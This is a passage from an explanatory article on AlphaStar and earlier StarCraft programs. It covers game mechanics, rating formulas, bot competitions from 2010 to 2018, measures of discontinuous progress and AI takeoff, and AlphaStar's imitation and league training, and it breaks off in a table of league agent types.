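# AlphaStar's jump past earlier StarCraft programs and what it says about the pace of AI progress

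## StarCraft, AlphaStar and how sudden progress is described

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, built AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professional players, something no StarCraft program had done in nearly a decade of competitions. By October 2019 it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's official European server. AlphaStar is now a common example in arguments about the pace of AI progress, because AI seems to have gone from poor to excellent at StarCraft almost at once.

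### How a game works

In the standard game, two players face each other, each starting with a small base and a few worker units. The workers gather minerals and gas, the two resources needed for everything else: more workers, buildings, soldiers and research into better weapons. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, summarize winning as four steps: accumulating resources, constructing production buildings, amassing an army and eliminating all of the opponent's buildings. A game usually lasts about ten minutes but can take anywhere from a few minutes to an hour.

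The steps compete for the same money. A player who spends early income on workers will be richer five minutes later but nearly defenceless until then. A player who spends it on soldiers can attack at once, but falls behind if the attack fails. Players call running the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro". Good micro can rescue a player with the smaller army.

Each player sees only the parts of the map within range of their own units. The rest is hidden by the "fog of war". To learn whether the opponent is preparing an early attack or building a large economy, a player has to send a unit to look, remember what it found, and guess what has changed since. Human players are also limited by the screen, which shows one patch of the map in detail beside a small overview of the whole, so a player watching a battle isn't watching their base. The fog applies to programs too, but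 the screen limits a program only if its designers impose that restriction, which matters for judging AlphaStar's first matches.

Each player picks one of three races before the game. The Protoss have a few powerful, expensive units, the Zerg have many cheap ones, and the Terrans fall somewhere in between. Each pairing of races requires its own plans, and professionals tend to specialise in one race.

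StarCraft players issue commands whenever they can instead of taking turns. At its faster setting, the game updates 22.4 times a second, or about 13,000 times in ten minutes. Players' speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). Vinyals and colleagues put most people between 30 and 300 APM, with more skilled players generally faster and professionals often exceeding 500 in bursts.

### Why it was hard for computers

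At every step, a program playing StarCraft has to choose which command to give, which units should carry it out and where. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post announcing the program, puts the average number of legal choices at about 10^26 per step. Accounts from 2017 give 10^8, and both figures are right because they describe different interfaces. The smaller figure is for an interface modelled on a mouse. On a coarse screen of 84 by 84 points, a player can draw about 50 million selection rectangles. The option of adding to an existing selection doubles that, which seems to account for nearly all of the 10^8 choices. AlphaStar's interface let it pick any subset of its units directly. Fifty units have about 10^15 subsets, and each can be combined with some 65,000 target points and several hundred types of command.

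So the game did not grow between the two counts. Also, 10^26 is not a fair measure of how much there is to learn, because distinct actions in StarCraft can lead to similar or even identical behaviour. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note this in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), the *Nature* paper on the finished program.

Delayed feedback is probably the worse problem. A game contains thousands of actions, and the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end. If a player loses in the twelfth minute because they skipped a building in the second, the result doesn't show that this was the cause. Chess and Go also give feedback late, but both players can see the whole board and have time to think between moves.

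StarCraft also has no single best strategy. In simplified terms, a greedy opening (all workers, no defence) beats a cautious one, the cautious opening beats an early rush, and the rush beats the greedy opening. DeepMind compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A program that learns only to beat its latest opponent can cycle through these openings for a long time without getting stronger.

### Two games called StarCraft

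The American company Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft in 1998 and an expansion, Brood War, at the end of that year. StarCraft II came out in 2010. It has the same three races and general design as the first game, but its units and code are different, and skill at one game only partly carries over to the other.

Programmers have been able to connect their own programs to Brood War since 2009, and most of the record of earlier StarCraft programs (or "bots") comes from Brood War competitions. AlphaStar played only StarCraft II, for which Blizzard released a public interface in August 2017. Anyone who measures progress from the bots of 2010 to AlphaStar is therefore comparing results from two different games, and has to decide what makes them comparable. Results against people are the most natural basis for comparison, since both games have professionals and amateurs.

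### What a rating means

Blizzard gives each player on StarCraft II's online ladder a Match Making Rating (MMR), pairs players of similar rating, and sorts them into seven leagues from Bronze up to Grandmaster. The number has meaning only as a prediction about games. In the model that Vinyals and colleagues took from Blizzard for the *Nature* paper, the chance that a player rated r beats an opponent rated r_i is approximately

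P(win) ≈ Φ((r − r_i) / 568)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The 568 comes from a longer expression, 400 × √(2 + u² + u_i²), in which u and u_i stand for the uncertainty of the two ratings. With both at the ladder's minimum of 0.1, the expression works out at 568.

A player rated 6,000 has a lead of 568 points over an opponent rated 5,432. The bracketed term is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the stronger player should win about 84 games in 100. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger player a 57% chance of winning, and a lead of 1,136 gives 98%. With larger leads, the weaker player hardly ever wins.

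The formula can also be used to estimate a player's rating from a list of opponents and results, by finding the rating that makes those results most probable. DeepMind computed AlphaStar's final ratings this way, using games spread over several accounts. To check the method, the team applied it to the 200 latest matches of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional, and got 6,334, compared with the ladder's own average of 6,336 for him.

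Percentiles are easy to confuse with ratings, but "top 0.2%" can cover players of very unequal strength. On the European ladder in 2019, a rating of 5,531 was above 99.51% of ranked players and a rating of 6,500 was above 99.96%. The difference is less than half a percentage point, yet by the formula the higher-rated player would win about 96% of games between the two.

A single rating also cannot express a rock-paper-scissors relation, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million such cycles among the saved versions of AlphaStar that played each other in training, with each version beating the next at least 70% of the time. The problem was much smaller against people on the ladder, where AlphaStar's win rates stayed close to what the rating formula predicts, as did those of human players rated above 6,000. But those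 games were anonymous, and opponents did not know what they were facing. The ratings do not measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly to look for a weakness.

Much of the writing on game programs uses Elo ratings, which work on the same principle as MMR but with different constants. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 76% of games under MMR, about 91% on the chess scale, and about 73% under the logistic formula used for AlphaStar's internal Elo ratings. An Elo gain during AlphaStar's training therefore doesn't equal a gain of the same number of MMR points. The zero point of the internal ratings is also arbitrary. On one scale in the *Nature* paper, zero is the Elite built-in AI, a strong scripted opponent that comes with StarCraft II, and on another it is a bot that never acts.

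### The order of events

- 4 November 2016: DeepMind and Blizzard announce the project. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, describes the team as "still a long way" from challenging a professional.
- 9 August 2017: the two companies release tools for connecting programs to StarCraft II. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, report that their learning agents cannot win one full game against the easiest built-in opponent.
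- 12 and 19 December 2018: AlphaStar beats TLO and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind keeps the matches secret.
- 24 January 2019: DeepMind announces the results in a live broadcast, during which MaNa beats a newer version with a restricted camera.
- 10 July 2019: DeepMind and Blizzard announce a test on the public ladder. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* sets out the terms: European server, anonymous accounts, all three races, and only opponents who have opted in.
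- 30 October 2019: *Nature* publishes the paper online.

How sudden AlphaStar's progress looks depends on which dates one compares, and a long gap between published results can make steady work look like a leap. Sixteen months passed between the release of the tools and the first win over a professional, but the change looked more sudden to the public. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that on 3 November 2018 Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the team, answered a question about playing the program that day with "it's still a bit early in the research". The program beat its first professional less than six weeks later, and the public learned of the win six weeks after that.

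### Jumps, rates and takeoff

Calling something a jump requires knowing what would have happened without it. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend predicted. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now brings it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes 10 to 100 years of progress at once as moderate and 100 years or more as large. It also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

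The measure is very sensitive to the earlier rate of progress. If progress in the same example had been 20 units a year, the invention would have come only five years early. In a field that was barely improving, almost any success counts as a huge discontinuity, so an estimate for AlphaStar depends as much on how fast earlier bots were improving as on AlphaStar's own strength.

A jump in level is also different from a rise in the rate of progress. Here are two invented series of yearly ratings, each of which had been gaining 50 points a year:

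- Jump in level: 1,000, 1,050, 1,100, 2,100, 2,150, 2,200.
- Rise in rate: 1,000, 1,050, 1,100, 1,300, 1,500, 1,700.

The first series has a 19-year discontinuity, after which progress continues at its earlier pace. The second never departs from its old trend by more than three years' worth of progress in any single year, so it has no discontinuity by AI Impacts' threshold. Yet if both continue, the second series passes the first within another four years. Someone who sees only the first reading after the break cannot know whether the old pace will return.

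In real technologies, a jump ahead of the trend and faster growth afterward sometimes occur together. AI Impacts found that a superconducting material of 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum working temperature, and that the trend then steepened from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that took the airspeed record in 1956, was a modest 19 years ahead of the trend, but average growth in the record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. The faster growth mattered more for future progress than the jumps did.

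The same distinction applies to the debate about AI takeoff, where AlphaStar most often comes up. "Takeoff" means the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI vastly more capable. A takeoff is fast if it happens too quickly for society to adjust along the way. It is continuous if each level of capability follows a slightly lower one that already had visible effects. A takeoff can be both. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in six months, through weekly releases each a little better than the last, the takeoff would be continuous and very likely fast.

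AlphaStar crossed most of the human range (the span from a beginner to the best human) in only one video game, and stopped near the top. What this jump shows about AI progress more broadly depends on its cause. If it came from something peculiar to StarCraft, such as a large budget being spent on a neglected problem for the first time, it is weak evidence about AI in general. If it came from the way learning systems improve once the necessary components are in place, similar jumps could happen in much more important skills.

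## StarCraft programs before AlphaStar, 2010 to 2018

Before AlphaStar, StarCraft programs mostly played each other. Three yearly Brood War competitions produced tens of thousands of games between bots. Bots rarely played strong humans, and none beat a professional. The baseline for AlphaStar therefore includes much more evidence about how the bots ranked against each other than about how well they played by human standards.

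### The competitions

The oldest competition for StarCraft programs began in 2010 at the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE). The conference on Computational Intelligence in Games (CIG) added a second in 2011. The Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT) also began in 2011, as a contest for 50 students on an AI course in Bratislava, and later opened to everyone. *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, reports that by 2017 AIIDE had 28 entrants, CIG had 20 and SSCAIT had 78.

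Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the first AIIDE competition in 2010 on two laptops, starting each game by hand. The University of Alberta took over in 2011, and David Churchill, a graduate student there, wrote software with an undergraduate to run the games automatically. The main tournament grew from about 60 games in 2010 to 41,580 in 2017. This account comes from Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*. He was both an organiser and a competitor, and led the work on UAlbertaBot, one of the strongest bots of the period.

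From 2011, AIIDE also required entrants to publish their source code, so a newcomer could start from the previous year's winner. More than ten of the bots competing in 2017 were based on UAlbertaBot.

The teams were small. *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* (Buro and Churchill, 2012) counts 13 academic and 5 independent teams among the 2011 entries, ranging from one person to an entire AI class at Berkeley. The games ran on 20 Windows XP machines in an undergraduate computer lab, only when students weren't using it. The programmers of the top three bots received a signed collector's edition of StarCraft II. Andrew Smith, a British software engineer, wrote Skynet, the AIIDE winner in 2011 and 2012. Vegard Mella, an independent programmer in Norway, wrote tscmoo, which won in 2015.

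Large companies entered these competitions late and did not dominate at first. Facebook's AI researchers entered a bot called CherryPi in 2017 and finished sixth at AIIDE, winning 69% of their games. The winner was ZZZKBot, written by a software engineer named Chris Coxe. CherryPi did win the open division of SSCAIT that winter. No team in these competitions had anything like the resources that DeepMind later put into AlphaStar.

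### How a typical program worked

Most bots had separate modules for assigning workers, placing buildings, scouting and controlling the army, plus a strategy module that decided what to build and when to attack. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, examined the source code of seven bots and found that most had a fixed script at the top level. Skynet, for instance, used the same opening against every opponent except Terran players in the games it analysed.

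Some modules below the script used search or simulation. UAlbertaBot took a goal, such as a certain number of each unit, and searched for the order of construction that would reach it soonest. Its 2011 version waited until it had enough zealots (the basic Protoss soldier), then sent them at the enemy base and never retreated. From 2012, it simulated battles to estimate who would win the current fight, and pressed on if the estimate was favourable or retreated if it wasn't.

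Learning usually meant choosing between scripts that a programmer had already written. From 2012, AIIDE let bots save results between games, and UAlbertaBot used these records to choose among three openings with a formula called UCB-1. In its standard form, the formula gives each opening the score

w + √(2 ln n / k)

where w is the share of games the bot has won with that opening, k is the number of times it has tried it, and n is its total number of games against that opponent. The bot plays whichever opening scores highest. Suppose one opening has won eight games out of ten and another has won one out of two. The first scores about 1.5 and the second about 2.1, so the bot tries the second again, because two games are too few to rule it out.

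This kind of learning helped, but it could not improve the openings themselves. UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60% to 68.6% during the 2012 tournament as it settled on its zealot rush. The other two openings were badly programmed, and Churchill calculated that the bot would have finished second instead of third if it had never tried them.

By 2017 a few bots used neural networks. A 13-person Chinese team trained one on recorded Brood War games to choose which units their bot, cpac, should produce. But all fifteen bots that Čertický and colleagues describe from that year still relied on hand-written rules for at least part of their play.

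### Overmind, the winner of 2010

The first AIIDE winner, Overmind, came from a large team at the University of California, Berkeley. It played Zerg, and its plan centred on the mutalisk, a fast flying unit that can attack while moving at no cost. A game went roughly like this:

1. Overmind built a second base early and protected it with cheap ground units and defensive towers.
2. It saved its income for a first group of mutalisks, and sent them to the enemy base.
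3. If the first attack didn't win outright, the mutalisks circled the edge of the base and killed whatever was undefended.
4. Once the opponent was weak enough, it attacked with everything.

Overmind moved its mutalisks using "potential fields", in which targets pull a unit toward them, dangers push it away, and the unit follows the sum of the forces. Expert human players stack their mutalisks on top of each other so that an opponent can't single out the damaged ones. EIS's *StarCraft AI Competition Results* (2010), the organisers' own account, reports the Berkeley team's objection that stacked mutalisks do not all fire. Overmind instead kept its mutalisks in constant motion, which would be exhausting to do by hand.

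Oriol Vinyals, who later co-led AlphaStar, was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and a former competitive player. He practised against Overmind, and the team called him its "coach". He told Groot in *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team* that expert rules determined the overall strategy, while fine control of the mutalisks was learned. So one of the earliest winning bots used some machine learning, in the part of the game where a computer had the clearest advantage.

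Overmind did not return in 2011. Its developers had found that early attacks by any of the three races beat it easily, and they did not want to publish their code. Berkeley students entered a Terran bot instead, and it came seventh. Vinyals saw Overmind's vulnerability as a limit of the whole approach, because a bot of that type has at most two or three build orders, and someone can study it and find the weaknesses.

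### Matches against people

AIIDE's organisers often invited a strong player to face the best bots after the competition. These matches and a 2017 event at Sejong University in Seoul are the best public evidence of how the bots compared with experts.

| Year | Human player | Opponents | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | =DoGo=, who had competed at the 2001 World Cyber Games | Top AIIDE bots | Won |
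| 2011 | Oriol Vinyals, several years out of practice | Skynet | 2–0 |
| 2012 | Mike "Bakuryu" Lange, among the best Zerg players outside Korea | Skynet | 2–0 |
| 2015 | Djem5, among the best Protoss players outside Korea | tscmoo, ZZZKBot, UAlbertaBot | 3–0, 2–0, 2–0 |
| 2017 | Song Byung-gu, a former world champion | MJBot, ZZZKBot, tscmoo, CherryPi | 4–0 |

Skynet came close to winning one of these games. In 2011 Vinyals opened greedily with an early second base, and Skynet happened to choose an early zealot attack, the best possible reply. The first zealots destroyed his defences, but Skynet then sent the rest in one at a time, which gave Vinyals time to recover and produce mutalisks. Skynet built too little to shoot them down. In the second game, Vinyals's tanks destroyed Skynet's units while those units were firing at harmless medics.

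The next year Bakuryu sent a few zerglings (small, fast Zerg soldiers) to run around inside Skynet's base. Skynet's zealots and half its workers chased them without success while Bakuryu built up his economy. A human player would have realised after a few seconds that the chase was pointless.

The organisers' report on the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015) describes how a useful module, tscmoo's battle simulator, became a weakness. It predicted that tscmoo's army would lose to Djem5's zealots, so the units retreated, but in different directions, which left the army weaker than if it had stayed together. The organisers add that the matches were a little unfair to bots designed for tournaments of thousands of games, where a risky opening can work well on average. They had also forgotten to copy tscmoo's saved results from the first game to the second, so it repeated an opening that had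 just lost. These problems could excuse a loss or two, but hardly a 7–0 total.

In 2017, Song won all four of his games against bots in a total of 27 minutes. BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* reports that the Norwegian bot, tscmoo, performed 19,000 actions per minute, compared with about 600 for a top player. Bots had been fast since 2010, but speed had not been enough to beat a professional. Song called some of the bots' reactions "stunning" but found the bots too cautious. He also told Lee, in *'AI still has long way to go'*, that they all played in a stereotyped way.

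Two weaker players also took part in the Sejong event, and their results are more informative than Song's. A novice, rated around 1,100 on a ladder, lost to ZZZKBot and tscmoo, and beat MJBot only because a programming error stopped the bot from finishing the game. A mid-level player, rated around 1,500, lost to all three. So the best bots of 2017 could beat some ordinary players, at least in single games, but their skill could have been anywhere in the very wide range between the mid-level player's and Song's. MJBot was designed to beat novice and mid-level players, yet it lost most of its practice games against 20 people.

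Experts' estimates fell in the lower part of this range. Ontañón and colleagues put the best bots of about 2013 at D to D+ on iCCup, an unofficial Brood War ladder. Average amateurs on iCCup ranked between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+. The 2015 AIIDE report says that several bots had beaten D-ranked players on iCCup and even a few C-ranked ones, but that people won most games after playing a bot once or twice and spotting its mistakes. Čertický and colleagues placed the strongest bots of 2017 at "an amateur human level". These estimates suggest some progress, but they came from different people using different standards, and "amateur" covers nearly everyone who plays.

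### Did the bots improve?

StarCraft bots improved against other bots, though not steadily. Between 2011 and 2013, Skynet, UAlbertaBot and AIUR took the top three places at the AIIDE competition in varying order, and the number of entrants fell to eight. Many new bots entered from 2014 onward. The top three bots of 2014 finished seventh, sixth and tenth in 2015.

The best direct test of progress is a tournament between bots from different years. *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports 9,450 games among 15 leading bots from the 2012 to 2015 AIIDE competitions. On average, a bot won 74% of its games against bots from earlier years and 25% against bots from later ones. Six of the bots were from 2015, and five of those took the top five places.

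A bot could rise in such a tournament without getting better at StarCraft in general, so these results don't necessarily show steady progress toward human skill. ZZZKBot won CIG in 2015 by relying on one early attack. It gathered 200 minerals, built the structure that produces zerglings and attacked at once, giving up any chance of a strong economy later. Defending usually requires pulling workers off their jobs to fight, which few bots could do. *StarCraft AI Competition* (Farooq, Oh and colleagues, 2016) describes the winner as a pure script "with no AI involved". In-Seok Oh, a co-author and former StarCraft II professional, stopped the attack easily when he played against the bot.

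Bots could also improve their results by preparing for particular opponents. UAlbertaBot won AIIDE in 2013, and the same version came seventh there in 2014 and tenth at CIG in 2015. Because the program was unchanged, its fall helps measure how much its opponents improved, but Churchill notes that several competitors had written strategies specifically to beat it, so part of the fall reflects that preparation. Rankings are also harder to interpret because results could be circular. In the 2011 AIIDE tournament, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat AIUR in 29 of 30, and AIUR beat Skynet in 19 of 30.

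Kim and colleagues also tested whether the gains held against human players. They recruited 45 people in three equal groups of novices, mid-level players and experts, a few of whom were semi-professionals. Each person played one game against each of six bots, from a pool of 18 dating from 2011 to 2015. The human players won 237 of the 270 games. Novices lost 28% of their games, mid-level players lost 8%, and experts lost one of their 90.

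After each game the players rated the bot's skills on a five-point scale. The ratings barely changed from the 2011 bots to the 2015 bots, apart from a slight rise for control of individual units. They also barely correlated with success against other bots (0.05). Players thought highly of the old Skynet versions, which did poorly in the cross-year tournament. At the end, 25 of the 45 players placed the bots at 2 on a scale from novice (1) to professional (5).

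Kim and colleagues conclude that, from a human standpoint, there had been little progress, but their results leave room for a milder view. The 2015 bots played a third of the games but accounted for 45% of the human losses, which works out at about 15 wins in 90 games, or 17%, compared with 10% for the older bots. The difference could be chance in a sample this small, but it hints that the newer bots were harder to beat, even if people didn't rate them as better players. Expert viewers also thought that later bots played a more standard game, with plans for the middle and late stages that the early rushing bots had lacked. The Sejong mid-level player's 0–3 loss in 2017 also looks worse than the mid-level results in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though that is only one person.

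The matches against experts can't show whether the bots improved, because even large improvements would hardly change the results. On StarCraft II's rating scale, a bot that went from 3,000 points behind a professional to 1,500 points behind would have made enormous progress, but would still win only about one game in 240. A run of defeats from 2010 to 2017 is therefore consistent both with no improvement and with a great deal of improvement from a low start. The opponents also changed from year to year, from a retired competitor to a former world champion.

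Nobody seems to have tested the leading bot every year in many games against rated amateurs of known and similar strength. Weber's group did something like this once, when it entered its own bot, EISBot, in 250 games against people on iCCup after the 2010 competition. The bots' rate of progress on a human scale before AlphaStar is therefore largely unknown, and any estimate of how many years early AlphaStar came has to assume a rate.

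### Learning programs in StarCraft II

StarCraft II has a much shorter record because Blizzard discouraged outside programs from connecting to it until the 2017 interface came out. DeepMind's learning agents from that year started from random play.

Vinyals and colleagues gave their agents a mouse-like interface with around 300 kinds of command, many of which also required choosing a point on the screen. The agents acted every eight frames, or about 180 times a minute, a reasonable speed for an intermediate player. In one setup they were rewarded only for the final result. In another they received the running score that the game computes from a player's resources, units and buildings, which gave much more frequent feedback. On small exercises, such as moving a soldier to a marked spot, the agents reached roughly the level of a novice. In the full game they made no significant progress with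 either reward.

In March 2018, Vinyals told Groot that the untrained agents would move the camera away from their base and fail to find it again. If a lucky click brought the base back into view, the agent might then select every worker and send them all somewhere useless. An agent that plays this way almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, got around the problem in September 2018 by no longer leaving most of the decisions to the agent. In *TSTARBOTS*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2018) replaced the millions of possible clicks with 165 ready-made actions for the Zerg race: 13 for constructing buildings, 22 for producing units, 27 for upgrades, 3 for gathering resources and 100 for combat. For combat, they divided the map into nine zones, added a tenth for the whole map, and wrote one command for each pair of zones, such as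 "units in zone A attack zone I".

This simplified tasks such as constructing a building, where a player has to decide when to build, which worker to use and where to put the building. Sun and colleagues argue that usually only the timing matters much, so they left that to the neural network and had ordinary code pick a random worker and a random legal location. The code also blocked actions that the game's rules did not allow at that moment. In battle, it made every unit shoot at the nearest enemy and run away when badly hurt.

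With these aids, their agent TStarBot1 learned from wins and losses alone. It trained against the game's built-in opponents, which have ten levels of difficulty. The top three cheat by getting extra resources or seeing parts of the map that should be hidden. In the version that Sun and colleagues trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the agent reached a win rate of at least 75% at roughly these points:

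| Built-in opponent | Frames of training |
|---|---|
| Level 2 (Easy) | 30 million |
| Level 4 (Hard) | 250 million |
| Level 6 (Very Hard) | 800 million |
| Level 9 (cheats) | 2 billion |
| Level 10 (cheats) | 3.5 billion |

This was a large advance on the 2017 agents, but it is hard to translate into a human rank. Sun and colleagues cite informal forum discussions that put the level 10 opponent between the Platinum and Diamond leagues, or within the top 30% to 50% of players. DeepMind put the Elite AI, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat, at around Gold. But a program could beat these opponents without being as good as a Gold or Diamond player, because the built-in programs follow narrow rules and Vinyals and colleagues describe them as easy to exploit. TStarBot1 was also trained and tested against the same opponents, only in Zerg-against-Zerg games on a single map.

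Tencent's second program, TStarBot2, also beat all ten levels, and it did so without learning. It followed expert rules throughout, in modules modelled on UAlbertaBot's. Hand-coded bots were still winning in Brood War too. At AIIDE in 2018, the last competition before AlphaStar's first matches, a hand-coded bot from Samsung researchers finished ahead of entries from Facebook and a Chinese group that made more use of machine learning. In MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout*, Churchill said the bots "aren't even close" to top professionals.

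## How AlphaStar learned, from imitation to league training

AlphaStar used one neural network per race to choose every command, without the hand-written openings or battle simulators of the tournament bots. These networks learned first by imitating recorded human games, then by playing millions of games against each other. DeepMind built an early version that played only Protoss for the matches of December 2018, and a reworked one for the public ladder in 2019. It published much more detail about the second.

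### What the network receives and what it puts out

The 2019 network receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings instead of a picture of the screen. The list gives the type, owner, position, health and current orders of each. The network also gets a coarse map of 128 by 128 squares and single numbers such as the player's minerals and the time elapsed. The list leaves out enemy units hidden by the fog of war, and gives only the owner, type and position of other enemy units outside the camera's view. Vinyals and colleagues note that it also includes some facts a human player has to remember or work out, such as a visible enemy unit's armour upgrades and how soon it can fire again.

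The network outputs a command with several parts: the type of action, the units that carry it out, the target, whether to queue the order behind earlier ones, whether to repeat it, and how long to wait before observing the game again (about 370 milliseconds on average). It chooses these parts in sequence, each depending on the earlier choices, which breaks one choice among 10^26 possible commands into a series of much smaller ones. After choosing "attack", for example, it picks the attackers and then the target.

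Several components inside the network make this possible:

- A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, compares every unit on the list with every other.
- An LSTM, a network with a running memory, carries information from one step to the next.
- A pointer network selects units by picking entries from the list.
- "Scatter connections" place what the network has computed about each unit at that unit's position on the map.

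DeepMind tested how much these parts mattered by adding them one at a time and training each version of the network only to imitate people. The baseline won 0% of its games against the Elite built-in AI. Letting the network choose its own delays raised the win rate to 7%. Then adding the pointer network raised it to 36%, the transformer to 71%, and scatter connections to 87%.

### Copying human games

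In the first stage, AlphaStar trained on 971,000 replays by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later project on learning from recorded games alone, gives an average game length of about 11 minutes, so the replays amount to roughly 20 years of play.

At each recorded moment, the network receives the state of the game and assigns a probability to every option for each part of the next command. Training adjusts the network to make the human's choice more probable. For a single choice, the error is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave that choice. The error is 1.6 if q was 20% and 0.1 if q was 90%.

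The network also received a short summary of the human player's plan, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and the types of unit, building and upgrade that appeared during the game. In 10% of cases the training program blanked out z, so the network learned to play both with and without a set plan.

DeepMind then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss-versus-Protoss games, this raised the win rate against the Elite AI from 87% to 96%. The imitation networks averaged a rating of 3,699 on the ladder, above 84% of ranked players, before they had learned from their own games.

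That is a large part of the distance from the earlier bots to the professionals, and the networks covered it by learning skills that people already had. Imitation didn't always work this well. When Vinyals and colleagues trained networks on human replays in 2017, one of their measures of progress was how often the networks built any army at all. Tencent's researchers also had trouble when they built a successor to the TStarBots. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained by plain imitation of about 310,000 Zerg games won 68% of its games against the Elite AI. Giving more weight to rare commands and less to waiting raised this to 85%.

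### Learning from wins and losses

In the second stage, the networks played whole games for a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A game involves thousands of commands, so AlphaStar used a "value function" to help work out which ones deserved credit. This function estimates from each position how the game will end. Training makes a command more likely in similar positions if it leads to a better result than the estimate, and less likely if the result is worse.

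During training, the value function had access to both players' information. This gave AlphaStar no unfair advantage in real games, because it doesn't use the value function when it plays. The extra information greatly improved learning, raising the average win rate against fixed opponents from 22% to 82% in a test.

Another difficulty is that a good attack can come before a terrible blunder. If training judges the attack only by the final result, it will discourage the attack along with the blunder. DeepMind's "upgoing policy update" replaces the final result with a return G, calculated backward from the end of the game:

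G_t = r_t + G_{t+1} if Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ≥ V(s_{t+1}), and otherwise G_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1})

Here r is the reward at a given step, V(s) is the expected result from position s, and Q(s, a) is the expected result after command a in that position. Suppose an attack leads to a position with an expected result of +0.6, but the agent then marches its army into a trap and loses. If the attack were scored by the final result, it would get −1. The upgoing rule stops the calculation just before the blunder, so the attack gets +0.6. Adding the rule raised the average win rate in the same kind of test from 73% to 82%.

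Even with good credit assignment, an agent is unlikely to discover a new strategy by chance. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose more often, so training moves it back to ground units. Using aircraft effectively takes a long, precise series of commands followed by skilful control, which random variation will almost never produce.

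DeepMind used the human games to get around this problem in three ways. Every agent started as a copy of an imitation network. DeepMind also penalized agents throughout reinforcement learning when their action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network, so a departure from human play had to win enough games to outweigh the penalty. In some training games, the most important agents received a plan z from a random human game and earned extra reward for following it. Part of this reward depended on "edit distance", which counts the changes needed to turn one build order into another. On the ladder, AlphaStar played without a set plan.

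### Why self-play goes in circles

No existing program was strong enough for AlphaStar to learn much from, so it had to train against agents produced during its own training. The simplest way to do this is self-play, in which an agent always faces its own latest version. DeepMind had used self-play with great success in chess and Go, but it works less well in games where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

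In StarCraft, such an agent can go from rushing to defending cautiously to building its economy at the expense of defense, improving against its current opponent each time. By then it has gone so long without facing a rush that it has forgotten how to stop one, so rushing works again and the cycle restarts.

DeepMind describes a related problem in which training concentrates on the strategies that are easier to improve. The neglected strategies then look even less effective, though they might have been better with practice.

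Fictitious self-play addresses the cycling by making the agent play all its past versions equally often. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the resulting mix of strategies in theory approaches a Nash equilibrium, a mix that no opponent can beat on average. But the agent spends much of its time beating old versions it can no longer learn from.

AlphaStar's version, prioritised fictitious self-play, chooses harder opponents more often. If C is the set of possible opponents and x_B is agent A's chance of beating opponent B, the probability that A's next game is against B is

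P(B) = (1 − x_B)^p / Σ_{C'∈C} (1 − x_{C'})^p

The exponent p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. DI-engine, an open-source reimplementation of the league, squares the term, which corresponds to p = 2. Here is how that works with three invented opponents:

| Opponent | Chance of beating it (x) | (1 − x)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old copy | 90% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Recent copy | 60% | 0.16 | 20% |
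| Troublesome specialist | 20% | 0.64 | 79% |

Fictitious self-play would give each opponent a third of the games. With the squared weight, the agent plays most of its games against the specialist, even if it beats everyone else in a league of hundreds. It plays no games against an opponent it always beats.

Struggling agents can instead use the weight x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength. In the example, the shares become 18%, 49% and 33%, so the recent copy gets the most games.

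### The league

Choosing past opponents well still doesn't help if nobody in the pool has found a particular weakness. DeepMind therefore trained some agents specifically to look for weaknesses. It compares them to friends who help a player practise against a certain strategy without trying to become the best player themselves. The 2019 league had twelve agents in training at once, and all twelve started from imitation networks:

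| Type | Number | Opponents | Restarts from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | The current main agents and all past players | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents only | Every time it saves a copy |
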